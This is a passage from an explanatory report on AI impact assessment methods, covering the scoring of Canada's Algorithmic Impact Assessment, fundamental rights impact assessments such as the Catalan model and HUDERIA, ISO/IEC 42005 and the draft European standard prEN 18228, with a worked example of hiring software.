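At Levels II to IV, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, it must also consult its lawyers, test the data and model for bias, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Even a project that scores 100% can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

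The government has since amended the directive, so some details may now differ. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stronger duties at the lower levels, including public notice and some training at Level I, approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, and staff who can override the system's decisions. It still required a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

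### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian federal department wants to use the same hiring software as the council, with the same cut-off of 60, and its answers total 90 risk points. Its raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53.3%, which is Level III.

If the department has 61 of the 77 mitigation points, it has 79.2% of the maximum and gets no deduction. With one more point it has 80.5%, so the tool takes 15% off the 90 risk points. That leaves 76.5 risk points, or 45.3% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level II.

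The one extra mitigation point removed 13.5 risk points, which is more than the whole decision area is worth and nearly as much as the algorithm area. The first 61 mitigation points didn't change the score, and any beyond the 62nd wouldn't change it further. A department with 30 mitigation points therefore can't lower its score by adding a few good safeguards, though it may have other reasons to add them.

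The change of level could matter a great deal to applicants. At Level II the software may reject everyone below 60 by itself, whereas at Level III a person must make the final decision, so the department arguably couldn't reject them without reading their applications. The department might earn the extra point through something unrelated to human review, such as publishing its procedure for fixing errors in data, if that answer carries a point.

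The deduction can lower a project's level if its raw score is in the lower part of its band. A project moves from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between 51% and about 59%. The range of scores that drop out of Level IV is wider. A project with 148 of the 169 risk points, or 87.6%, falls to 74.4%, which is Level III, where it needs one expert reviewer instead of two and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

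A department can also get the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are 87% of the maximum. The directive separately requires some consultation, such as with lawyers, but not with the people the system will affect.

### What happens when the tool adds everything together

Because the tool adds the areas together, low scores in some can offset a very high score in another. For example, a system could score the maximum on every impact question and on the decision question, and zero elsewhere. Its effects on people's rights, health and income would all be very high, irreversible and permanent. But its total would be 52 + 8 = 60 points, or 35.5%, which is Level II, so the 2023 directive would let it make decisions without a person.

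The opposite system, with no impact or decision points but the maximum in every other area, would score 109 points, or 64.5%, which is Level III. The AIA would therefore assign a higher level to a system that can do little harm than to one that can do severe harm.

Neither system is realistic, because a system that makes grave decisions about people will almost certainly use personal information and will probably score points for public scrutiny too. But the first system would need 27 more points to reach Level III and 69 more to reach Level IV, out of the 109 available in the other areas. If a department built a simple, explainable program itself and ran it on a small amount of its own data, the program might not score that many, even if it decided who lost their disability benefits.

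This is hard to reconcile with the directive's descriptions of the levels. In the 2023 text, Level IV decisions are those that will often have "irreversible and perpetual" effects, a description that fits the 60-point system exactly. But the directive requires departments to apply the duties that the AIA determines, so the score prevails over the description.

A simple remedy would be to let some answers set a minimum level. For example, a very high and irreversible effect on health could mean at least Level III, whatever the total. Neither the formula in the official guide nor the 2023 directive has such a rule, and the public description of the code mentions only points and totals.

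Peer review provides a partial check. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the department's answers are accurate, whether its documents support them, and whether any discrepancies point to a different level. That could catch a department that rated a high impact as moderate. It wouldn't help with the 60-point system, because its answers are all correct, and a project that its department wrongly scores at Level I doesn't get a peer review.

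### Unknown answers and credit for mitigations

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has, but for risk questions it means that not knowing adds the fewest points. For example, if the hiring software's provider won't disclose how the algorithm works, the department may not know whether it could explain a rejection, and would then choose the lowest-scoring answer. A department that investigates and finds a problem can therefore get a higher score than one that doesn't investigate.

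One possible reason for the instruction is that departments first complete the AIA at the start of the design phase, when they don't know much. If every unknown counted as the worst case, most early projects might be rated Level III or IV. The second AIA, completed before the system goes into use, should correct the first. But this works only if the department has found out the answers by then, and some may be trade secrets.

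The 2025 wording partly addresses the problem. A department can now answer "unsure", and must explain why, when asked whether the training data represents the people concerned and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. A reader at least learns that the department doesn't know. The guide makes no exception to the general instruction for questions with an "unsure" option, though it would make sense for the instruction not to apply there and for "unsure" to add points.

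Safeguards that a department reports on the form can lower its score by 15%. The guide also states that carrying out the measures that the directive requires "does not alter the impact level", which is consistent with the deduction because those duties follow from the result. If they also counted as mitigations, a department could reach Level III, have a person make the final decisions as required, drop to Level II and then let the software decide alone.

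In practice the separation isn't complete. The mitigation questions cover appeals, which the directive requires at every level. An earlier draft, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), also includes a question on whether the department has analysed its data for effects by gender and similar factors, and the directive requires such an analysis from Level II upwards. So a department may earn part of its deduction by doing what the directive already requires. Since it must complete a second AIA before launch, measures it adopted because of the first result can count in the second.

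### The case for a scored form

The main argument for the AIA is that duties should be proportionate to the risk. A tool that sorts routine forms doesn't need two expert reviewers and a decision by ministers, and if every project required this, departments would probably look for ways to avoid the process. Minor projects therefore have to be separated from serious ones, and a points total does this quickly.

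Fixed points also make the results more consistent, since two teams that give the same answers will get the same level. But the teams still have to agree on the answers. They must judge whether a decision could have a "moderate" or a "high" impact on someone's economic interests, and the question doesn't define either term in amounts of money. The scoring confines this subjective judgment to the answers, where a reader can find it and disagree.

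The AIA is unusually open. The government publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and the results page shows why a system got its level. The AIA is also fairly easy to use. The web page for a previous version, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, estimated that answering its roughly 80 questions would take at least 35 minutes. Gathering the information takes longer, and the Secretariat recommends a team from several disciplines.

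The same openness makes the form easier to game. On its web page, the government invites departments to use the tool as often as they like, and it doesn't see the answers they enter. A team could try different answers until the level dropped. It would then have to publish its final answers and be ready to produce supporting documents. Those requirements should deter outright falsehoods more than convenient choices between "moderate" and "high".

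### What a yes or no leaves out

A more basic criticism is that a yes-or-no answer reveals very little about why a system might fail. For example, the federal department with the hiring software states on the form before launch whether it has compared the system's performance for people of different genders, ages and so on, and then whether it found differences. It answers yes to both. The second answer would be the same for a gap of 1 percentage point or 40. It would also be the same whether the software marked women down for career breaks or misread the names of women's colleges, though those faults need different repairs.

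The next question, also yes or no, is whether the difference is "justified". It is the hardest question in the assessment, and the form includes no standard for answering it.

The 2025 wording has text boxes beside many of these questions, including one for the difference in performance and any measures to address it. A department could enter the 12-point gap there, along with its cause and what it plans to do. But the score depends on the options selected, not the text, so a careful explanation and a vague one get the same score. The box also has no prompt for who will carry out the measures or by when.

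Kaye also warns that people can misread scores in general, especially if the guidance is thin, and that reducing complex legal ideas such as discrimination to a number can remove their context. The article reports that the immigration lawyer Will Tao was surprised to find that the immigration department had published its analysis of effects by gender and age alongside the AIA for a tool that sorts work permit applications. That analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised people, which the score could not have shown.

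The score can still be useful for its official purpose, which is to decide how much scrutiny a project needs, just as a hospital can sort patients by urgency before anyone has a diagnosis. But a Level II score doesn't mean the system is safe, and a department can complete the form without understanding how its system could fail.

### How official reviews have changed the tool

The questionnaire has grown from around 57 questions in an early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, to 106 in the current one. Most of the documented changes come from periodic reviews of the directive. The reviews were originally due every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise.

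The third review had the clearest effect on how the AIA works. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, three officials on the responsible team, pointed out that the directive set no date for publishing an AIA, so a department could wait until well after a system was in use. They also noted that the directive didn't cover services inside the government, even though the media had reported that automated tools were shortlisting candidates for senior public service jobs, and that the AIA didn't ask departments to justify automating a decision.

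The April 2023 update followed that review. Departments must now publish the AIA before a system goes into use, and must also publish the peer review or a summary of it. On the form, they explain why they want to automate, whether they considered other ways of doing the work, and what would happen without the system. Bitar and colleagues also recommended a review every two years instead of every six months, partly because constant reviewing left the team less time to help departments use the directive. The government adopted that recommendation too.

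The fourth review, which included consultations in the winter of 2024–25, changed what departments have to explain. Between the draft of autumn 2024 and the wording of spring 2025, the government added the question about biases in the training data, with its "unsure" option, and the question about whether a difference in performance is justified. It also added a question about whether there are groups to whom the department should not apply the system. Most of these new questions come with a text box, which partly addresses the criticism of yes/no questions.

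But the government also removed three questions from its autumn draft. One asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. Another asked whether the system's effectiveness exceeded its potential impacts, which is close to the comparison of risks and benefits that California requires. The third asked whether the project was on a list of uses that would pose "undue risks" to the people concerned. The list was to appear in an appendix to another directive, and it might have given officials a reason to stop a project regardless of its score.

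## How fundamental rights assessments rate severity and likelihood

Canada's AIA adds all its points together, whereas methods based on fundamental rights usually rate each affected right separately. With separate ratings, if the council's software discriminates against women, protecting their personal data well does not improve the rating for discrimination.

The reason is legal, since respecting one of a person's rights doesn't entitle an organisation to infringe another. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) gives the example of a discriminatory credit-scoring system, which good data protection can't make acceptable.

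Suppose the council considers four rights and rates the risk to non-discrimination as very high and the other three risks as low. If it scored these as 4, 1, 1 and 1, the average would be 1.75, slightly below medium. Adding two more rights that the software barely affects would lower the average to 1.5. With separate ratings, the risk to non-discrimination stays very high no matter how many low risks are added.

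The drawback of rating each right separately is that it gives no overall result. If a rival product discriminates less but needs more personal data, the council can't tell from the separate ratings which to buy. Mantelero suggests a radial graph, which shows the level for each right side by side, but the council would still have to choose between the products.

### The Catalan model step by step

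The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented its FRIA model to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group, so his 2024 article explains much of the reasoning behind the model. The group tried the model on four real cases. In an application for an award, APDCAT (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among those that have adopted it. Adoption is better evidence that the model is usable than that its ratings are accurate.

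In October 2026 APDCAT released free desktop software that takes the user through the model. It runs on the user's computer without a remote connection and exports the result as a PDF or Word file.

The user first enters the system's name, version, owner and underlying AI models, then answers six questions about it. A longer form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en Xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the FRIA with a DPIA. An early question is whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same results. Mantelero would ask about alternatives at the start and again at the end, when the assessors know the risks. For the council, the obvious alternative is for recruiters to read every application.

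Next the user selects the rights that the system could affect. Mantelero warns against splitting a right into pieces and then counting the same harm twice. He also wants assessors to consult case law, because courts have already worked out much of what each right protects.

For each right, the user then gives four ratings. The names in the table come from the template, and the explanations from Mantelero's article.

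| Rating | What the assessor judges | Contributes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | How probable the adverse consequences are | Likelihood |
| Exposure | How much of the group at risk the system could affect | Likelihood |
| Gravity | How serious the harm to the right would be, including for vulnerable or dependent people | Severity |
| Effort | How hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects | Severity |

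One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and another combines gravity and effort into severity. A third combines likelihood and severity into the overall risk to the right being assessed.

Mantelero recommends four levels (low, medium, high and very high), partly because an even number leaves no middle option for an undecided assessor. He rejects numerical scores because, he argues, nobody can measure how much a credit-scoring system discriminates in the exact way a sensor measures a room's temperature. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the European Commission's method for EU-funded researchers also has four levels for each right, with no numbers and no averaging across rights.

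Exposure refers to the people who could suffer the harm, not to the whole population. If a government used AI to award aid to families with three or more children, the assessor would ask how many of those families the system could affect. For discrimination by the council's software, the relevant group is the qualified women who apply, and the software scores all of them.

### One right before and after a mitigation

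Mantelero thinks experts should design the matrix to suit each case. Suppose the council's experts choose the matrix below and use it for all three combinations. This matrix is invented for illustration, and the Catalan model's tables may give different results.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
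| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

The council starts with non-discrimination. Among qualified applicants, 30 of every 100 women and 18 of every 100 men score below the cut-off, so the council rates the probability that a qualified woman misses an interview as high. It rates exposure as very high because the software scores every applicant. It rates gravity as high, since a woman could miss out on a job because of her sex. It rates effort as medium because it can still interview her if it finds the mistake before filling the post.

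Reading a random tenth of the low-scoring applications would leave 27 women below the cut-off. The council would still call that number high, so no rating would change.

Suppose recruiters read every application that scores between 40 and 60, and a trial shows that this recovers 20 of the 30 women and 12 of the 18 men. The residual figures are 10 in 100 for women and 6 in 100 for men, so the council lowers the probability to medium.

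| Non-discrimination | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | High | Medium |
| Exposure | Very high | Very high |
| **Likelihood** | **Very high** | **High** |
| Gravity | High | High |
| Effort | Medium | Medium |
| **Severity** | **High** | **High** |
| **Overall risk** | **Very high** | **High** |

Severity doesn't change, which fits Mantelero's view that mitigation in a human rights assessment means making the harm less likely, because an organisation that only softens the consequences has accepted some damage to the right. The last item in Article 27 requires measures in case a risk "materialises". Mantelero reads this more broadly than the wording suggests, arguing that a risk materialises when the deployer designs the use, before anyone suffers harm. On that reading, the council must try to prevent the harm as well as prepare for complaints.

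The example also shows some weaknesses. The new measure cuts the number of women who miss out by two thirds and narrows the gap to 4 points, within the 5-point limit the council could have set itself. Yet the risk is still rated high. The matrix also has no rule for deciding whether a high risk is acceptable.

The result also depends on how the matrix treats combinations that fall halfway between two levels. The council's matrix rounds them up. If it rounded them down, likelihood would be high and severity medium both before and after the mitigation, so the overall risk would stay medium and an effective measure would appear to have achieved nothing. This is a good reason for assessors to record every choice they make in designing a matrix, as Mantelero asks.

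The software recalculates the residual risk from the ratings that the user enters, but it cannot check them. APDCAT says that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". The council would have got the same result if it had skipped the trial and guessed that probability would fall to medium. Mantelero sets a higher standard, saying that an assessment must demonstrate that its measures reduce the risk. To meet it, the council would have to attach the trial's figures.

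### How HUDERIA and the ECNL guide compare

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own method, called HUDERIA. It is wider in scope than the Catalan model because it also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting resources a year later. HUDERIA isn't binding, and organisations can choose which parts to use.

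The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. In the context analysis, assessors look for "risk factors", conditions that tend to accompany harm without necessarily causing it. For the council's hiring software, these might include a history of bias in local hiring, known limitations of the software, and recruiters with no training in how to use a score. The assessors then map the possible impacts, decide how much further work the system needs, and consider whether AI is appropriate at all.

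The Catalan column below draws on Mantelero's article as well as the template.

| | Catalan approach | HUDERIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Gravity and effort | Scale (seriousness), scope and reversibility |
| Reversibility | Part of effort | A variable of its own |
| Affected groups | Exposure covers how much of the group is at risk; vulnerability counts towards gravity | Scope covers the number of people and their vulnerability or protected characteristics |
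| Duration | Part of gravity, but not of exposure | Part of scope |
| Participation | Stakeholders can help with the ratings | A separate element, used "as appropriate" |

The Catalan approach includes the number of people affected in likelihood, while HUDERIA includes it in severity. Suppose the council used the software only to hire librarians. Far fewer women would apply, so a HUDERIA assessor might lower the scope rating. A Catalan assessor might keep the exposure rating at very high, because the software would still score every woman who applied.

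A harm to more people is worse in total, but an absolute count can hide a small group that suffers badly. Mantelero makes this criticism of the Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal, from which HUDERIA developed. The proposal's lowest band for the number of people affected went up to 10,000, so a health system that discriminated against all 5,000 of a country's patients with a rare disease would have fallen in that band. The proposal also tied gravity to duration, so "catastrophic" harms were always irreversible and "serious" ones never were. The adopted method separates reversibility from scale and mentions vulnerability under scope, which addresses part of the criticism.

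HUDERIA gives participation a more prominent place than the AI Act does. The Act mentions it only in a recital, which says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups. The European Parliament had proposed that most deployers should involve such representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final text left this out. Mantelero regards participation as the underdeveloped part of the FRIA and notes that it is difficult in practice because people whom an AI system treats alike may not know they have anything in common. If recruitment software marks applicants down for career breaks, the women it rejects have probably never met, and no organisation represents them.

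*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, published in December 2025 by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the assessment into five phases and bases it on international and regional human rights standards. It treats the FRIA as a structured discussion of adverse impacts, and warns that reducing it to a checklist would be "inherently dangerous". The Danish Institute had published guidance on assessing digital activities in 2020, and ECNL had co-written a framework in 2023 for involving affected people in assessments of AI.

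The guide's firmest requirement is that a FRIA must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. This would rule out the common shortcut of assessing a system after committing to it. If the council had already signed a five-year contract for the software, even excellent ratings would come too late to influence the purchase.

### Whether anyone should rate a right

Some legal scholars object to rating risks to fundamental rights at all. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave among those whose work supports the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction. Mantelero describes a related argument that Yeung and Bygrave make about data protection. They argue that an organisation can't lawfully go ahead with something that would clearly violate a right, so a risk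 assessment has a role only in borderline cases. For example, if the council's software deducted points from every woman for being a woman, the council would need to switch it off however the risk was rated.

In borderline cases, lawyers ask different questions from those on a rating form. Under EU equality law, a neutral rule that puts women at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The council's aim of hiring good staff without wasting time is legitimate. But if reading every application would take recruiters only two extra days per vacancy, the cut-off would be hard to call necessary.

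The ratings don't account for the two days it would take to read everything. The rating would still be high if it took two months, even though that might change the legal answer. The critics are therefore right that the council can't tell from the final label whether it may keep the cut-off.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act can't work without rating risks, because it imposes stricter duties on riskier systems and someone has to decide which those are. They accept that money is a poor measure for most rights, even though an EU court once awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. An ordinal scale avoids this problem because it only ranks harms. Courts already do something similar when they decide that one person's privacy outweighs another's freedom to do business, or that an interference is serious enough to need a stronger justification.

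In the worked example, rating helps the council decide what to examine first. It would investigate the very high risk to non-discrimination before a low risk to personal data. The four ratings also give a critic specific judgments to dispute, which might be harder to find in general prose about proportionality. A trade union could point out that the council usually discovers its mistakes after it has filled the post, when a rejected woman can no longer get the job. If the council accepted this and raised effort from medium to very high, severity would become very high, and so would the overall risk, even after the mitigation.

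#### How to combine severity and probability

Even people who accept ratings disagree about how to combine them. The simplest formula is expected risk, in which the assessor multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = P₁ × S₁ + P₂ × S₂ + …

Suppose the council's software delays half of all applications by a day, which has a severity of 2, and exposes the medical records of one applicant in a thousand, which has a severity of 1,000. Each harm adds 1 to the total (0.5 × 2 and 0.001 × 1,000), so the formula gives the common, minor harm the same weight as the rare, severe one.

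Gasiola and colleagues prefer a "severity-first" approach. The assessor sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the harms above it. The medical records would pass the threshold and the delay wouldn't. They argue that the AI Act already works roughly this way. For example, its ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions, doesn't depend on how often a match is wrong.

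Assessing severity first also saves effort, because probability is often hard to estimate. But it can miss small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues themselves mention social media posts, each of which might affect a user's mental health only slightly, while thousands could seriously damage it.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which an organisation picks the interpretation that gives it the lowest risk. In the council example, a given qualified woman has a 30% chance of falling below the cut-off. If ten qualified women apply, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Both figures are correct, but an organisation might rate the likelihood as medium using the first and very high using the second. It could also collect very little data, observe no harm, and conclude that the probability is zero.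 Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make this kind of selection harder.

#### Where the benefits come in

The deeper disagreement is about when to weigh a system's benefits. Mantelero first rates the effect on each right, and only then asks whether a competing interest prevails. He is strict about which interests count. In his view, evidence that tracking drivers in real time makes traffic management cheaper neither reduces the effect on their rights nor justifies it. He also criticizes the Dutch FRAIA because he thinks it places other public values on the same level as fundamental rights.

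Gasiola and colleagues include benefits in the risk classification itself. They weigh the expected harm against the system's purpose, then weigh the remaining risk against the cost of regulating it. They are mainly explaining how the Act sorts systems into risk levels, not designing a form for deployers, and lawmakers do have to consider costs when they set those levels.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a model from climate science in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what is done in response. After estimating the size of the risk, the assessor applies a balancing test to decide whether the system is suitable.

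For a deployer's FRIA, it seems better to keep the two steps separate. If the council counted the recruiters' saved time in its rating, an outsider couldn't tell whether a "medium" meant that the software did little harm, or that it did a lot of harm and saved a lot of money. If the council instead records a high risk and separately explains why it thinks the cut-off is necessary, an equality body can accept the rating and reject the explanation.

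### What software can fill in

Most organisations that must complete a FRIA for a system that handles personal data will also need a DPIA, so it makes sense to reuse the answers. In 2025 researchers worked on formal vocabularies for this purpose, which give each element of an assessment a fixed label that software can recognise. If the council labels job applicants in its DPIA as the people whose data it uses, a program can copy them into the FRIA's list of affected people. Other researchers designed a framework for carrying out both assessments together.

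APDCAT described DPD en Xarxa's work on joining the two assessments as a way to reduce the burden on organisations. MediaLaws' *FRIAct*, a tool based on the AI Act, begins with a questionnaire about the system's purpose, technical features and affected populations. The answers produce a risk indicator, and a separate matrix then adds to the analysis.

How much a program can reuse varies widely across the six parts of Article 27. The table applies these parts to the council's software.

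| Part of the FRIA | What the DPIA can supply | What someone still has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the deployer will use the system | The purpose of the processing and the data involved | The cut-off of 60 and what recruiters do with the scores |
| Period and frequency of use | How long the council keeps the data | How often it will run the software |
| People affected | The applicants whose data the council holds | People with no data in the system, such as women who decided not to apply |
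| Specific risks | Leaks, inaccurate data and some effects on applicants | The gap between women and men, and the four ratings for each right |
| Human oversight | Any safeguards against fully automated decisions | Whether recruiters have the time and authority to overrule a score |
| Response to harm | The procedure for requests about personal data | Who suspends the software, and how a rejected applicant gets another chance |

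A broader DPIA could supply more, because the GDPR refers to people's rights and freedoms in general, not only to privacy. Mantelero argues that data protection authorities could already require a DPIA very close to a FRIA, but he says they have made little use of that power.

The template shows how easily data protection could dominate a combined form. Of its 64 pages, the first 20 are largely a shared description, the DPIA takes up about 40, and the last five contain the whole FRIA, including its questionnaire and risk tables. Length is a crude measure of importance, but officials who reach the FRIA after some 60 pages may have little energy left to judge gravity.

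A particular danger is that a program might copy a rating along with the facts. The DPIA part of the template has its own entries for initial probability and residual risk, but they concern data security. If the council has encrypted its files well, the probability of a leak may be low. That is unrelated to the probability that a qualified woman misses an interview, even though both forms use the word "probability" and might concern the same applicants.

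Mantelero is sceptical of automation for a more general reason. He says a questionnaire can help with planning and describing a system, but an automated one needs uniform answers, and effects on rights depend on local circumstances. His own group's model now exists as software, which isn't necessarily inconsistent, because people make the ratings while APDCAT's program organises them and calculates the result. APDCAT recommends a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management.

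A program could also flag a rating that has no evidence attached, or a probability that the council lowered without describing any new measure. It could recalculate the result with a different matrix to show whether the conclusion depends on rounding. But it couldn't determine from a DPIA that reading every application would take only two extra days, because nobody filling in a DPIA would normally have a reason to find that out.

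## How standards bodies and AI companies structure their assessments

The Catalan model gives assessors four ratings and a set of tables for combining them. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, lets each organisation choose its own rating scale and decide how much harm is acceptable.

### ISO/IEC 42005

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in May 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, including the council and the provider of its hiring software. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for a copy, which a rejected applicant would have to buy to check whether the council had followed the standard.

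*ISO/IEC 42005:2025* is guidance. Its instructions mostly use the word "should", and the law firm CMS notes that it doesn't require certification, although CMS also refers to the standard's "key requirements".

Half of the standard is about running the process and half is about the written record, which should cover:

- the system's purpose and functions, and its intended and unintended uses
- the data and its quality
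- the algorithms and models
- where people will use the system, and in which languages
- the people it affects directly, and others with an interest in it
- its benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- the measures that address them

An organisation should consider a new assessment when something relevant changes, and should reassess before it makes the change. ISO/IEC's final draft (January 2025) lists many such changes, including those to the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, the law and the sectors in which the organisation works. The draft has the same clause headings as the published text that BSI (2025) issued as a British Standard.

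That works if the council plans to raise its cut-off from 60 to 70, but many changes are unplanned. If a large local employer closed and hundreds of its staff applied to the council, the gap between women and men might widen even though nobody had changed the software. The council would notice only if it was monitoring the results, and it decides how often to do that.

An organisation can also reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems, as long as it documents its definition of the term. Suppose the council defined high-risk systems as those that decide whom to hire. Its software wouldn't count, because it only determines whose applications recruiters read, and the recruiters decide whom to hire. The council would have followed the guidance, even though a critic could object to its definition.

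#### The scale and the acceptable level

Under the standard, an organisation sets its own scales for rating impacts and its own thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and "restricted" uses, which laws, contracts or internal policies limit. According to CMS, the thresholds should take account of the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and the assessor should consider how large and how likely each impact is.

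None of this defines "high". One council could use the word only for harms that reach 1,000 people, and another could use it whenever a woman loses an interview because of her sex, so their ratings would not be comparable.

This freedom is practical, since the same standard has to work for a hospital and a maker of video games. But the final draft includes an organisation's "risk appetite" among the factors that can shape its process. That is sensible when a company is risking its own money, but in the council's case the applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in how much of it the council is willing to accept.

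A related problem arises if the council treats the assessment as part of its ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. ISO's general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, the council might record the 12-point gap as a small chance of a lawsuit, because few rejected women would learn about it. An impact assessment should record the gap as a harm to the women whether or not any of them sues.

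#### The connection to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. It requires an organisation to have a process for assessing impacts on people and society and to keep the results. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do such an assessment, and an annex matches its guidance to the requirements of 42001.

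Organisations commonly get certified against the management standard, 42001, but not against 42005. An outside auditor can check that the council has an assessment process, that it used the process for the hiring software and that someone approved the result. The certificate covers how the council manages its AI. It doesn't show that a 12-point gap is acceptable, because 42001, like 42005, doesn't set a limit.

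### The draft European standard on risk management

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, which is separate from the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to help providers do this. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

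The May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), adapts methods from product safety. The provider of the council's software would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Its managers adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company sets criteria under that policy.
2. It identifies the software's purpose, the ways people might foreseeably misuse it, and the hazards.
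3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It reduces the unacceptable risks, following an order of priority. Product-safety standards usually put changes to the design first and warnings to users last.
5. It checks that the measures work, then evaluates each residual risk and the overall residual risk.
6. After the sale, it collects information about the software in use and acts on it.

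The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two providers could both follow the steps and reach different decisions about the same risk. Suppose one provider allows a gap of up to 15 points between qualified women and men, and a competitor allows only 5. If both products have a 12-point gap, the first provider can sell its software as it is, while the second has to fix its product.

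Even so, this is firmer than ISO/IEC 42005. If a provider commits to 15 points, a regulator can test that figure and question the choice. That would be harder if the provider had only rated its risk as "medium".

Some legal scholars think a standard shouldn't contain a figure for how much interference with a right is acceptable. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the law must decide this. CEN and CENELEC have respected that division by leaving the figure out, but the decision then passes to the provider, which has no more democratic authority than a standards committee and profits from the sale. Equality law limits the damage, since a company can't make unlawful discrimination lawful by setting a lenient criterion, but a court would usually consider the matter only after someone had been harmed.

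The draft's annex on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights is "informative", which in a standard means that providers don't have to follow it. The step on overall residual risk also fits rights badly. A provider can reasonably add up several small risks of injury, but good data protection can't compensate for discrimination, as Mantelero argues about credit scoring.

The standard also could not replace the council's own assessment, because the provider may not know how the council will use the scores. The council chose the cut-off of 60. If the provider assumed instead that recruiters would read every application and use the scores only to sort them, it might correctly find little harm.

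#### Where the draft stands

prEN 18228 is still a draft. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. National bodies then invited comments at different times. Finland's SFS (2026) accepted them from 10 May to 9 July 2026, and the German consultation on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ran from 11 September to 11 November.

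If national members approve a draft at this stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the usual final vote under an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. They would then deal with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If a human rights organisation found a serious fault in the annex on rights, the first edition might therefore be published with the fault still in it. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

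After publication, the standard would gain its full legal effect only once the European Commission had reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities would then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, gives an idea of how long prEN 18228 might take. National members rejected the draft of EN 18286 in January 2026 and sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal a little under nine months later, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be ready around August 2027, about four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

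According to ETUC's newsletter, European bodies may adopt ISO/IEC 42001 but do not intend it to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore still have to show separately that it meets Article 9 of the Act.

### Microsoft's template

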